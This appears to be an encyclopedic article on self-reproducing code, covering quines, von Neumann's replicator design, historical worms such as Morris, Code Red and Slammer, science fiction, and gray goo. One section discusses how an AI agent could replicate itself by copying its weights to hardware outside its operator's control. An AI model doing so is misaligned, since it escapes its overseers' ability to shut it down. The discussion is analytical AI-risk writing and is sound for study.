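# Self-Reproducing Code in Science Fiction, Computer Security and AI Risk

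## What self-reproducing code is and how it works

Self-reproducing code is software that produces a working copy of itself when it runs. Computer viruses and worms are the best-known kinds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, before anyone had written a self-reproducing program. Programmers have since written such programs as puzzles, research tools, pranks and weapons. Science fiction writers took up the idea early and mostly expected it to cause trouble. Researchers now test whether an AI system can install and start a copy of itself on another computer.

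The smallest examples do nothing except reproduce. This one, in the programming language Python, is 31 characters long:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

Run it, and the same 31 characters appear on the screen.

### How a program can print itself

The program has two instructions. The first stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `s`. The second, `print(s%s)`, prints the result of `s%s`. In Python, a percent sign after a piece of text inserts the value on its right into a blank in that text. Here the text and the value are both `s`, so Python inserts a copy of the text into its own blank.

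In the form, `%r` marks the blank, which Python fills with the value in quotation marks, as a programmer would type it. `%%` stands for an ordinary percent sign, since a single one would look like the start of a blank. Python works through the form from left to right. It outputs `s=` unchanged, replaces `%r` with the whole stored text in quotation marks, outputs `;print(s`, turns `%%` into `%`, and finishes with `s)`. Joined in order, these pieces make up the original program.

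The Python program prints its own code without taking any input or looking at its own file. A program could cheat by opening its file and printing the contents. Some languages also accept an empty file as a valid program, which in a sense prints itself because it prints nothing. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that a self-printing program that needs no such shortcut exists in any language powerful enough to express every computation, not only in Python. Programmers call these programs quines, a name that Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1979 after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

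A program can't reproduce itself just by storing its whole text and printing it. It would also need a command to print the text, so it would always be longer than what it prints. Adding that command to the stored text would make the program longer again, and so on forever. The 31-character program avoids this by storing its own text with a blank where the stored text would go. When it runs, it fills the blank with the text it has stored.

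Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used to compete with friends in college to write the shortest self-reproducing program. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, pointed out a property that matters more than length. Such a program can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which it reproduces along with everything else. The Python version can carry some too:

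```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#hello';print(s%s)#hello
```

Python ignores whatever follows the `#`, so the extra word does nothing, but it appears in every copy. Instructions that did something would be copied the same way.

### Von Neumann's builder, copier, controller and description

The general design is older than any of these programs. In a talk in September 1948, von Neumann (1948), in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, imagined a machine in a reservoir where spare parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. Could it assemble, out of those parts, another machine exactly like itself? Von Neumann showed that it could, given four components:

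- a builder, A, which takes a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the parts around it;
- a copier, B, which takes any description and makes a second one just like it, whatever the description is about;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a description, on something like a punched tape.

Write I(X) for the description of a machine X. The controller first has the builder construct X from I(X). Next it has the copier duplicate I(X), and it inserts the duplicate into the new X. Finally it separates the new machine from the old one and, in von Neumann's phrase, turns it loose. Call the three working parts together D, so that D = A + B + C. Then, for any machine X:

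D with I(X) produces X with I(X).

Nothing prevents X from being D itself, and in that case:

D with I(D) produces D with I(D).

That is self-reproduction, from parts none of which can reproduce alone.

I(D) describes only the builder, the copier and the controller. It doesn't describe itself, which avoids the regress of needing a description of the description, and so on. The new machine gets its description from the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark, whatever is on it. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the subject, identify this dual use of the tape as the fundamental feature of the design. The machine interprets the tape once, as instructions, and copies it once without interpreting it. Von Neumann added that the order of construction isn't circular either, because an engineer can finish D before writing I(D), and attaching the description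 doesn't change D.

The Python program uses its stored text in the same two ways. The text is the form that lays out the new program, and it is also the value that goes in the form's blank, where Python reproduces it as data without acting on it.

In later work, von Neumann considered whether a machine could reproduce without a description, by examining itself and duplicating what it finds. He expected this to fail because a working machine reacts to probing, so it would change while the copier was still examining it. A description avoids this problem because it stays the same while it is being read.

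The dual use also explains heredity. Suppose someone adds a word to the working half of the Python program and leaves the stored text alone:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)#hello
```

The output is the plain 31-character original. The addition is gone after one generation. Now suppose the addition goes into the stored text only:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#hello';print(s%s)
```

This time the word appears in both halves of the output, and in every later generation. A change to the description appears in the offspring because the builder follows the description, and it persists because the copier duplicates it. Many changes are fatal, though. If `print` is misspelled as `prnt` in the stored text, the program still runs once, but its offspring stops with an error and produces no copy.

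Von Neumann noticed the same pattern and compared the description to a gene. Arbitrary changes to it would usually be lethal. But a description can also cover an extra device, F, which the machine builds at each reproduction and which plays no part in the copying. A change within F does not prevent reproduction, and the machine's descendants produce F′ as a by-product instead of F. The comparison with a gene has held up in one respect that matters for software, which is that a description does nothing without a machine to build from it. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's point that the genetic script contains only a description of the function it specifies and not the function itself.

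Von Neumann's design proves that a machine can reproduce itself, but it is far from an engineering plan. As Taylor and Dorin point out, it has no fuel supply and no means of repair. His detailed version, on a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules, needs roughly 200,000 squares for one machine and its tape, and forty years passed before anyone ran even a simplified form of it on a computer. A self-reproducing system can be smaller when its surroundings provide more of what it needs. The Python program has only 31 characters because the Python interpreter, itself a large program, does nearly all of the building.

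### Viruses, worms and AI agents

Whatever the code lacks comes from its host, the machine, program or person whose resources a copy uses. Computers make copying unusually easy. A program on a disk is already a passive file, so it can serve as its own description, and every operating system has a command for copying files. Practical self-reproducing code therefore doesn't need the quine's indirect method. It copies its own file or its own bytes in memory, which would break the rules of the quine puzzle. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, explained that this is possible because there is no fundamental distinction between information that a computer can use as data and information that it can use as a program. Von Neumann had to arrange for the tape to serve as both, but any file on a computer can.

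A virus is self-reproducing code that inserts itself into other programs and runs when they run. Cohen called this insertion infection, and his definition allows the infected program to contain "a possibly evolved copy" of the virus. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) gives the length of a typical virus of the time as 200 to 4,000 bytes, about as much as a few paragraphs of text. Spafford divided a virus into the part that spreads it and the payload, which is whatever else the virus does, if anything, and corresponds to von Neumann's F.

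The definition of a virus does not require it to do harm. Cohen gave the example of a benign virus that looks for programs on a disk, asks the user's permission, compresses the programs, and attaches itself to them so that it can unpack them each time they run. He estimated that it could save more than half the space that programs took up on an average system, though they would take somewhat longer to start.

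A worm runs on its own and moves from machine to machine over a network. It leaves other programs unmodified, which Spafford considers the clear difference from a virus. Worms can be benign, like the ones Xerox researchers described in 1982, which did office chores. *Worm*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE, also requires that a worm begin spreading without any action by a user. Some famous cases fail that test, including ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in May 2000 but ran only when a recipient opened it. The need for a click affects how fast such a program can spread, but it seems a poor reason to deny that the program reproduces, since the program still makes the copies.

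AI systems have more components. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run the model. A large model's file can be hundreds of gigabytes, tens of millions of times the size of Spafford's viruses. Like the tape without a builder, weights do nothing until other software loads them. The harness is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that can use tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching for a file, reading it, running a command, looking at the result and trying something else.

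To reproduce in full, an agent has to copy both its weights and its harness to another machine and start them there. If the copy runs and responds, it is a replica. The model does not need to know what its weights contain, just as the copier in von Neumann's scheme copied the tape without interpreting it. For an agent, the copier is an ordinary file-transfer command. The hard parts are gaining access to the weights and finding a machine big enough to run them.

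### Copying, self-modification and self-improvement

Self-reproducing code copies itself as it runs. Plenty of other software exists in millions of copies, but only because people copy it. They copy a popular game, for example, because they want to play it, and they stop when they lose interest.

A self-modifying program rewrites some of its own instructions, but this alone does not create another copy of the program. A program can both modify and reproduce itself, and Cohen's words "possibly evolved" allow for a virus that alters each copy it makes.

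The most damaging confusion is between self-reproduction and self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system. Self-reproduction increases the number of systems at a given level of ability, while self-improvement raises that level. A worm that has spread to a thousand machines is no more capable than it was on the first. An AI that designs a more capable successor has not copied itself, because the successor is a new model with its own weights. Either process can happen without the other, and precautions against one may do nothing about the other. For example, a company that keeps a model's weights from being copied elsewhere has not prevented that model from helping to design the next one.

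Self-replication and self-improvement can reinforce each other. A thousand copies of a capable AI researcher can work in parallel, and they may design a system that is better at copying itself. Improvement can also happen without a designer, when copies vary and the variants that copy themselves better take over. This happened in Tierra, an artificial world of competing programs.

Von Neumann was interested in both processes, which may be one source of the confusion. Machine tools are generally more complicated than the things they make, but von Neumann argued that this holds only below a certain level of complication. Above it, machines can reproduce themselves or build something more elaborate. In his 1948 scheme, however, a more elaborate product needs a longer description, which either a person supplies or a chance alteration produces. The builder follows the description on the tape and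 the copier duplicates it, but no part of the machine devises a new one. Self-improvement in the AI sense would need a part that does.

Taylor and Dorin distinguish three things that a self-reproducing machine might do: make faithful copies of itself, make copies that can evolve, and also manufacture other goods. Von Neumann's design could do all three. A worm with no payload only makes faithful copies, which is enough to make it self-reproducing code.

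### Hard cases

A loose definition of self-reproducing code includes a lot of ordinary software. Spafford complained that Cohen's formal definition of a virus (a more mathematical one than the sentence about infection) covered compilers, which translate a programmer's text into runnable form, as well as text editors and standard file-transfer programs. All of them can produce a copy of themselves if somebody points them at their own files. But they are then acting only as von Neumann's copier, which duplicates whatever it is given, and a person has to give them their own files to copy.

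Von Neumann had a similar problem with crystals, which grow by repeating their own structure, though people don't generally regard this as reproduction in any interesting sense. Taylor and Dorin report that he addressed it by requiring the machine to be able to pass on changes as well as make copies. For code, it is usually enough to check whether the copy can make another copy without someone stepping in to do it.

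A chain letter gets copied, but it fails the check for self-reproducing code. It promises luck to readers who copy it and send it on, and threatens those who don't. The letter contains only a description. Its readers act as builder, copier and controller, and any of them can throw it away. Whether a text passes depends on what reads it. Spafford noted that some text editors carry out commands in a file as soon as they open it, so what looks like a plain document can spread a virus. If an AI assistant reads a chain letter and forwards it because of an instruction in the letter, no person makes the copy, and the letter meets the definition.

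An installer puts a program on a computer without the user handling the individual files. It is not self-reproducing, because it normally installs some other program and a person fetches and starts it. An installer that also sent itself to the next machine and started there would be a worm, even if it asked the user first. Spafford mentions "liveware", Harold Thimbleby's term for software that carries updates from place to place, announces its presence and asks the user's permission before it does anything, but still does the copying itself.

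Cloud services are harder to classify. Many automatically start more instances (separate running copies) as traffic grows and shut them down as it falls. Usually a separate management program starts the instances from a stored image. The service is then like a car from an automated factory, where neither the car nor the factory reproduces. But a programmer could also let the service itself order another instance from the same image, and each new instance could then do the same. That would be self-reproducing code, but it would ordinarily remain under the control of the operator, who sets a maximum number of instances, pays the bill and can shut them all down.

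Much the same is true of an AI agent that launches a second agent. Coding agents do this to divide their work. The harness opens another session with the same model, gives it part of the task and collects the result. The weights stay on the same servers and serve both sessions. If the second agent cannot launch agents of its own, the process ends after one generation.

Suppose instead that the agent installs its harness on a second machine, and the new harness contacts the same model over the internet. Only the harness has been copied, so the company that runs the model can stop every copy by cutting off access. To make a copy that the company cannot switch off, the agent must also copy the weights and run them on hardware outside the company's control. A report that an AI "copied itself" could refer to any of these cases, which call for very different degrees of alarm.

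Novelists have mostly skipped the borderline cases and written about harm, imagining three main kinds. In the first, copies clog or disable the computers that an economy runs on. In the second, copies that can do human work displace people from their jobs and eventually from ownership. In the third, copies that spread through what people read and hear change a culture, including what its members believe and remember.

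## Why reproduction is singled out as the dangerous ability

Software can cause all three kinds of harm without reproducing. A faulty update can stop an airline's computers, and a program that never copies itself can replace a clerk or mislead its readers. People who write rules for new technology still single out reproduction. Taylor and Dorin cite the Asilomar AI Principles, which more than 3,800 AI researchers and other endorsers had signed by 2020. Under one of them, AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures". Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who study self-replicating machines, wanted the law to forbid any physical replicator that is not inherently safe.

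The reasoning behind such rules is older than computers, and different authors supplied different parts of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Copies cost almost nothing. Someone pays to design the first one, and after that each copy needs only materials or computer time.
2. Copies multiply without a human decision.
3. Nobody can recall them all.
4. Copies can vary, and the variants that copy themselves best become more common.
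5. Copies use resources that people need.

The conclusion is that a small mistake or a single malicious act can become a lasting rival to human activity.

Self-reproducing code can turn a small mistake into a lasting rival to people. The mistake can be small because copying takes few resources and needs no one's approval, so the damage doesn't depend on how much work the person responsible puts in. The rival lasts because a cleanup that removes 999 of 1,000 copies leaves one that can start again. Variation makes the cleanup harder, since a remedy that works on the original may fail on its descendants. The copies are rivals only if they use something that people want.

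Reproduction clearly makes some living things dangerous. A landowner released about two dozen rabbits in southern Australia in 1859, and their descendants stripped pasture across much of the continent. When the government released a rabbit-killing virus in 1950, most of the rabbits died, and the resistant survivors multiplied. People disagree about which machines, if any, could similarly spread from a small number and recover after most of them were destroyed.

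### Butler's steam engines

The idea of a self-reproducing machine did not always cause alarm. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley imagined a watch that made other watches, but only to argue that it would still need a designer. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is closer to the modern fear, although its creature isn't a machine. Victor Frankenstein agrees to make the creature a mate, then abandons the work when he realises that the pair might reproduce and their descendants could threaten the human species.

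Samuel Butler applied the fear to machines in June 1863, when The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under a pen name. Butler was a sheep farmer there and had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He predicted that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on Earth and keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. They would depend on people in this way "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed".

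Butler wrote that humans would always build new machines, but soon afterwards he allowed that machines might take over the work, because people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

The takeover he described did not depend on it, however, because more people every day were already spending their lives tending machines. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, they were already enslaved. This is an early form of the premise that nobody can recall the copies, but Butler's reason was unusual. He worried that people could no longer manage without the machines, even though steam engines are easy to find and smash.

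Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in three chapters that present a treatise against machines. He had an answer to the obvious objection that a steam engine has no reproductive system. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, he argued that machines make nearly all other machines, and that reproduction is often a joint effort in nature too. Many plants need bees to carry their pollen, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. On this view, people play the bees' role for machines, and they put enormous effort into making machines "breed better and better" because they profit from it.

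The comparison with bees explains well how machines become numerous, but it is less convincing about control. Unlike a bee, which cannot decide that there are enough flowers, an engineer can refuse to build another engine. Butler would presumably reply that the engineer's competitors will build it anyway. It is also hard to tell how serious he was, since commentators still disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin or mocking him, and in 1865 he published a second letter that treated machines as extra limbs that had made people more capable.

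Other writers of the period supplied the remaining premises. In about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall gave a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in which he described a machine that makes others like itself. In his description, the copies differ slightly by accident, and those best at finding fuel stay active longest. George Eliot, in her last book (1879), imagined machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" that put first unskilled and then skilled people out of work.

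### The lost formula in R.U.R.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, is about machines that cannot reproduce. A factory makes them from biochemical parts as cheap workers, and their designers left out feelings and the ability to reproduce as unnecessary. Robots do most of the work in the factory too, but the formula for the living material in their bodies stays in a safe, out of reach of both competitors and robots.

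When the robots revolt, they kill everyone except a few people inside the factory. The survivors plan to bargain with the formula, since without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. Then they discover that the formula has already been destroyed.

Of the early writers Taylor and Dorin survey, only Čapek gave much attention to how people might control robots' reproduction. In his play the control works as designed, but it saves almost nobody because the factory has already built enough robots to win a war. The robots' inability to reproduce limits only how long their victory will last, and even that limit is uncertain by the end, when two robots fall in love and seem able to have children. Trying to make AI safe by preventing it from copying itself faces a similar difficulty if companies are willing to make the copies.

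### Joy's bomb

The best-known modern argument for singling out reproduction came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots of molecular size) differ from earlier dangers because they can self-replicate. He wrote that one bot can become many, whereas a bomb "is blown up only once."

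Joy also expected the new technologies to be more accessible than nuclear weapons, which most people couldn't build because they took rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or a careless laboratory could start a catastrophe that would spread by replication. His worst cases need both easy access and replication, but one can occur without the other. A deadly virus multiplies but may be very hard to obtain, and a poison that anyone can mix at home doesn't multiply.

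Joy thought self-replication was less dangerous in computer networks than in newer technologies. He had worked on networks for much of the previous 25 years and knew that messages passing between machines could replicate out of control. At worst, he expected this to disable a machine or take down a network, whereas he thought the newer replicators could do substantial damage in the physical world. This difference depends on how many physical systems stop working when a network fails, and that number has grown since 2000.

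### Objections and replies

One objection is that copies need hosts, so no replicator can grow forever. In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse described this dependence using the word *Rahmen*, or frame, meaning everything outside a self-reproducing system that it needs to reproduce, such as energy, raw materials, tools and ready-made parts. A system that needs an elaborate frame can reproduce only where someone has provided one. For the 31-character Python program, the frame includes the Python interpreter.

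The need for hosts limits the number of copies, but it doesn't protect the hosts. A worm that runs only on hospital computers can keep spreading until it has infected all of them. The limit also matters less when suitable hosts are common. As University of Toronto Magazine reported, the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that natural chemicals are too varied to sustain runaway replicators. Computers are much more alike, because their makers want the same programs to run on all of them. The objection is therefore stronger for nanobots than for small worms. It is also somewhat stronger for large AI models, which need expensive hardware that most computers lack.

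A different objection is that people already copy software by the billion, and nearly all of it does no harm. Computer viruses are a better test of the argument because they copy themselves, while ordinary software is copied by people. In his reply to Joy, *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, pointed out that people had once feared viruses would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, defences had improved along with the viruses, and the damage came to "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and networks.

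Kurzweil gave no calculation for that figure, but his general point was reasonable. He also addressed the objection that viruses are too mild to be a fair test. Because viruses rarely kill, he argued, more people are willing to release them and defenders can be more relaxed, whereas a lethal replicator would provoke a far stronger response. That response helps only if it comes in time, and Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Comparing total damage with total benefit is also a poor guide to the worst single case, which is what worried Joy.

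The strongest objection to this argument is that useful machines multiply because people want them. When someone buys a second dishwasher, the increase in dishwashers doesn't threaten the buyer. Buyers also select which machines multiply, and they tend to favour those that serve them well.

Butler's answer was that machines gain ground because people want them. Each purchase can be sensible, while together the purchases leave people unable to live without the machines. Joy's essay quotes a similar scenario from the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, in which people gradually hand over decisions because machines decide better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". This dependence may well be a real danger, but the machines in Kaczynski's passage don't have to copy themselves, so a ban on self-reproducing code would do nothing to prevent it.

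Some engineers have tried to design replicators for which the premises are false. Kurzweil describes Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which a replicator does not contain the code for making another one and has to get it from a secure central server. The server's owners can stop all reproduction by shutting it off. The AI agent that copies only its harness depends on a company's model over the internet in much the same way. Taylor and Dorin mention guidelines from 2000 that addressed variation instead, advising against any replicator design that could survive mutation or evolve. Precautions like these work only when designers want their replicators to be safe, since a designer can deliberately leave them out.

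### Drexler's regret over gray goo

"Gray goo" was the most influential version of the argument and the one that went furthest beyond the engineering. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology, the use of tiny machines to build products from atoms and molecules. He warned, in a passage Joy quoted, that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler called such replicators gray goo to emphasise that machines able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

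The warning took up a small part of the book, but it became one of the best-known ideas about nanotechnology. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured swarms of evolving nanobots, and the future King Charles III asked the Royal Society to look into the field's risks.

By then Drexler had dropped the design that the warning was about. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described factories in which molecular-scale tools, fixed in place, pass parts along as on an assembly line. According to the Foresight Institute's press release *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a tool removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The release also includes the abstract of a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, who concluded that highly productive nanofactories would not require self-replicating nanomachines.

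Joy wrote his essay eight years after *Nanosystems*, but he went back to *Engines of Creation* because a physicist had told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. He inferred that "assemblers", Drexler's molecular building machines, were quite likely within 20 years. The inference was weak, since a molecule that works as a switch is far from a machine that can build another machine. No assembler had been built when the 20 years ended in 2020. The science writer Philip Ball thought that Drexler's nanobots would not work and that nobody was seriously trying to make them. He quoted the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who called assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle".

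Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, said that in hindsight he would have chosen a less catchy name than "gray goo", and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have started with the desktop factory, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm. Drexler (2008), in *No gooey nonsense*, dismissed the gray goo stories as "popular fantasies" that had grown out of quite different statements in his book.

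This was only a partial retraction. Drexler still held that no physical law rules out runaway replication, and that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. He and Phoenix wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator. But he no longer thought anyone would have a reason to build one, since it would be difficult to make and worse at manufacturing than a factory. He was more worried about what people would deliberately do with the technology, especially in military competition.

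The five premises describe what happens once a replicator exists, but not who would build the first one. Drexler's answer for gray goo was that almost nobody would bother to build it. That answer doesn't apply to software, because a single programmer with an ordinary computer can write a virus, and many have, some just to see whether it would work.

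## How fast copies spread

Around 1969, Gregory Benford, then a young physicist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, wrote a few lines of code that attached themselves to programs on their way to one of the laboratory's terminals. He recalled 30 years later, in *The Scarred Man Returns*, that the lines appeared in other programs within hours and in a lot of unrelated code by the next day. He then ended the experiment by sending people a message about the lines.

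Benford's code spread slowly enough that one person could catch up with it by sending a message. People who fear self-reproducing code assume that copies usually spread too fast for that. Whether they do depends on how quickly the number of copies doubles, and on how long people take to notice them, find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it.

### Two programs named VIRUS

Benford turned the idea into a short story, "The Scarred Man", which the magazine *Venture* published in May 1970. Two men named Sapiro and Garner work for a powerful computer company, ICS, and hide a program called VIRUS in one of its machines. VIRUS dials seven-digit telephone numbers at random. It hangs up on people but sends a copy of itself to any ICS computer that answers, and the copy starts dialling too. VIRUS charges the computing time to whichever customer's account is active. Each machine makes a call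 about every 20 minutes, and Garner calculates that VIRUS will reach half the ICS computers in North America in five months.

The two men quit and set up as consultants. Programmers notice that standard jobs are taking longer, and they blame a fault in the machines. The consultants do their first repair free and then charge "incredible fees" for a cure called VACCINE. They only delete VIRUS, but assistants spend hours on fake work to make the job look difficult. They never run out of customers, because a machine that still has VIRUS will eventually call a repaired one and infect it again. The program works perfectly, but the scheme collapses because Garner sells the secret to ICS, whose agents drive Sapiro into hiding and eventually kill him.

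David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) describes a similar program, also named VIRUS. Spafford (1991) summarises the subplot in *The Internet Worm Incident*. An unethical scientist creates VIRUS and plans to sell the cure, again called VACCINE. Infected machines become too slow to do anything except infect others. Then noise on a telephone line alters VIRUS, and VACCINE stops working. The first printing may have omitted this passage. In *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, May (1994) recalled that the publisher had cut it and later restored it, but he didn't have his copy to hand.

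3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) quotes a conversation from the novel about defences. One character suggests not connecting the data banks to the telephone. The other replies that nothing else would be efficient enough, and that for every VACCINE somebody could write a VIRUS that is immune to it. Computer owners can therefore keep paying for new cures or give up the connection.

In the same conversation, VIRUS erases itself from each computer after moving to the next. A program like that could annoy one owner after another, but there would only be one copy at a time. It could overrun a network only if the old copy stayed and kept dialling alongside the new one.

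### How the numbers grow

When old copies stay, their number follows a formula that also describes epidemics. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied it to computer worms. Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts and I the number already infected. Let b be the contact rate, which is how many vulnerable hosts one copy finds per unit of time at the start. Then:

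new infections per unit of time = b × I × (1 − I/N)

The infected hosts make b × I contacts. A fraction I/N of these reach hosts that already have the worm, so only a fraction 1 − I/N produce new infections. At first I/N is close to zero, so the number of copies doubles in a constant time of ln 2 / b (about 0.69 / b). If each copy finds 1.8 new hosts an hour, for example, the number doubles every 23 minutes. Growth slows as more contacts reach infected hosts, and it stops when no uninfected hosts remain.

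Suppose a worm starts with one copy and there are 75,000 vulnerable hosts. Without any slowdown, it would need about 16 doublings to infect them all, since 16 doublings give 65,536 copies. In the formula, growth slows as uninfected hosts run out. After 16 doubling times the worm has reached only about half of the hosts, and it needs about three more doubling times to reach 90%.

| Doubling time | Time to reach half the hosts | Time to reach 90% |
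|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | a little over 2 minutes | a little under 3 minutes |
| 37 minutes | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| 3 days | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |

A larger network gives people little extra time, because a thousand times as many hosts adds only ten doublings if b stays the same. The worm is still rare for most of the time it takes to spread. After eight doublings it has 256 hosts, about one in 300, and few people have reason to suspect it. Someone who notices it then has just over a minute before it reaches half the hosts if it doubles every 8.5 seconds, and more than three weeks if it doubles every three days.

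Garner's estimate of five months is also reasonable. A machine that calls every 20 minutes makes 72 calls a day, and there are ten million seven-digit numbers. If about 8,400 of those numbers belonged to ICS computers, VIRUS would double every 11 or 12 days and reach half of the computers in five months. (A real seven-digit call reaches only one area code, but there is no such limit in the story.) Five months is plenty of time to respond, but the programmers in the story waste it because they think the machines are faulty.

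Staniford and colleagues kept the formula simple by assuming that N is fixed, every copy has the same b, an infected host stays infected, and reinfecting it has no effect. Real outbreaks have broken all of these assumptions.

### The Morris worm and repeated infection

The Morris worm could infect the same computer many times. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the Internet connected about 60,000 computers. The Los Angeles Times, in *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, reported that it had disabled 6,000 of them and suggested that a John Brunner novel might have given Morris the idea. The worm spread by exploiting flaws in standard network software and guessing weak passwords. It didn't destroy any data, but so many copies ran on each infected machine that they left little capacity for anything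 else.

The worm had a rule to prevent this. A new copy checked whether another was already running on the machine, and if so, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to quit. Spafford explained that the chosen copy first kept guessing passwords for some time. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit, and Spafford called these copies "immortal". If the worm entered a machine 70 times, it would leave about ten permanent copies there. Spafford suggested that this exception may have been a defence against decoys, since an administrator could otherwise have run a fake worm that made every new copy quit.

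The check for other copies was also unreliable. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that copies could fail to detect each other if they started within a few seconds of one another or if the machine was slow. Extra copies slowed the machine, which made the next check more likely to fail. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting to run on one machine rose to 100 within about an hour, when fewer than ten would have been normal. On a computer at Princeton, the average reached 68 and the machine crashed.

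It is less clear how the overload affected the worm's spread to other machines. Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies. Spafford, writing in the online digest RISKS (1988) during the outbreak, thought the overload was lucky because slow machines spread the worm less. Extra copies plausibly sped up the spread from lightly loaded machines and slowed it from machines close to a standstill. The overload also made the worm conspicuous, which Eichin and Rochlis considered critical to its failure.

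The surviving timeline is too rough to calculate a doubling time, but the worm spread across the country from Cornell to Stanford within about four hours. Less than 12 hours after the first sightings, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to stop it.

Getting the instructions to other people took longer. At 3:34 on the first morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, anonymously posted a warning with three steps for stopping the worm. The warning was stuck at one relay computer for 20 hours. Many sites had also shut down their mail because the worm was spreading through it. Eichin and Rochlis called this a serious mistake, since the worm had other ways in and the mail carried the instructions for stopping it. Completely disconnecting a site from the network did work, but its users then lost network access, which Gerrold's character had refused to accept.

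### Code Red and the slow pace of patching

The Code Red worm of July 2001 exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Its first version spread poorly because of a programming mistake. Every copy used the same lists of supposedly random addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. As a result, the number of infected machines grew linearly instead of exponentially.

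A version without the mistake appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked it by recording which machines tried to contact unused internet addresses. In *Code-Red*, they report 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

Published figures for Code Red's doubling time disagree. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives 37 minutes, but Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server initially found 1.8 others an hour, which implies 23 minutes. The shorter time fits the events of the day better. The new version appeared at about 10:00 Universal Time and would have needed about 18 doublings to spread from a single server. At 23 minutes each, the doublings would have ended at about 17:00, when the curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the data reaches its halfway point. At 37 minutes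 each, they would have ended after 21:00.

Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, and by then it had found most of the servers it could infect. Some computers with inaccurate clocks kept spreading it, and on 1 August it began spreading widely again and infected about 275,000 hosts by the end of the day.

People had plenty of time to prevent both outbreaks. Microsoft released a patch fixing the faulty software 23 days before the first, and heavy news coverage warned of the second. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected machines each day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned.

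Many owners probably didn't know that the warnings applied to them. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Moore and colleagues therefore suspected that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Restarting a computer removed Code Red but left the flaw in place, much as Sapiro's repairs left his customers open to another call. Some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

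Patching one machine also protects others, because a worm that picks addresses at random takes longer to find a vulnerable host when fewer are left. Staniford and colleagues estimated that b fell from 1.8 an hour in the first outbreak to 0.7 in the second, and inferred that people had fixed slightly more than half the servers between the two. Direct counts suggest they had fixed fewer. Only 32% of the surveyed machines had the patch when the worm returned, and it still infected about three-quarters as many hosts as before.

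### Slammer and the limits of the network

The Slammer worm appeared early on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 computers running Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

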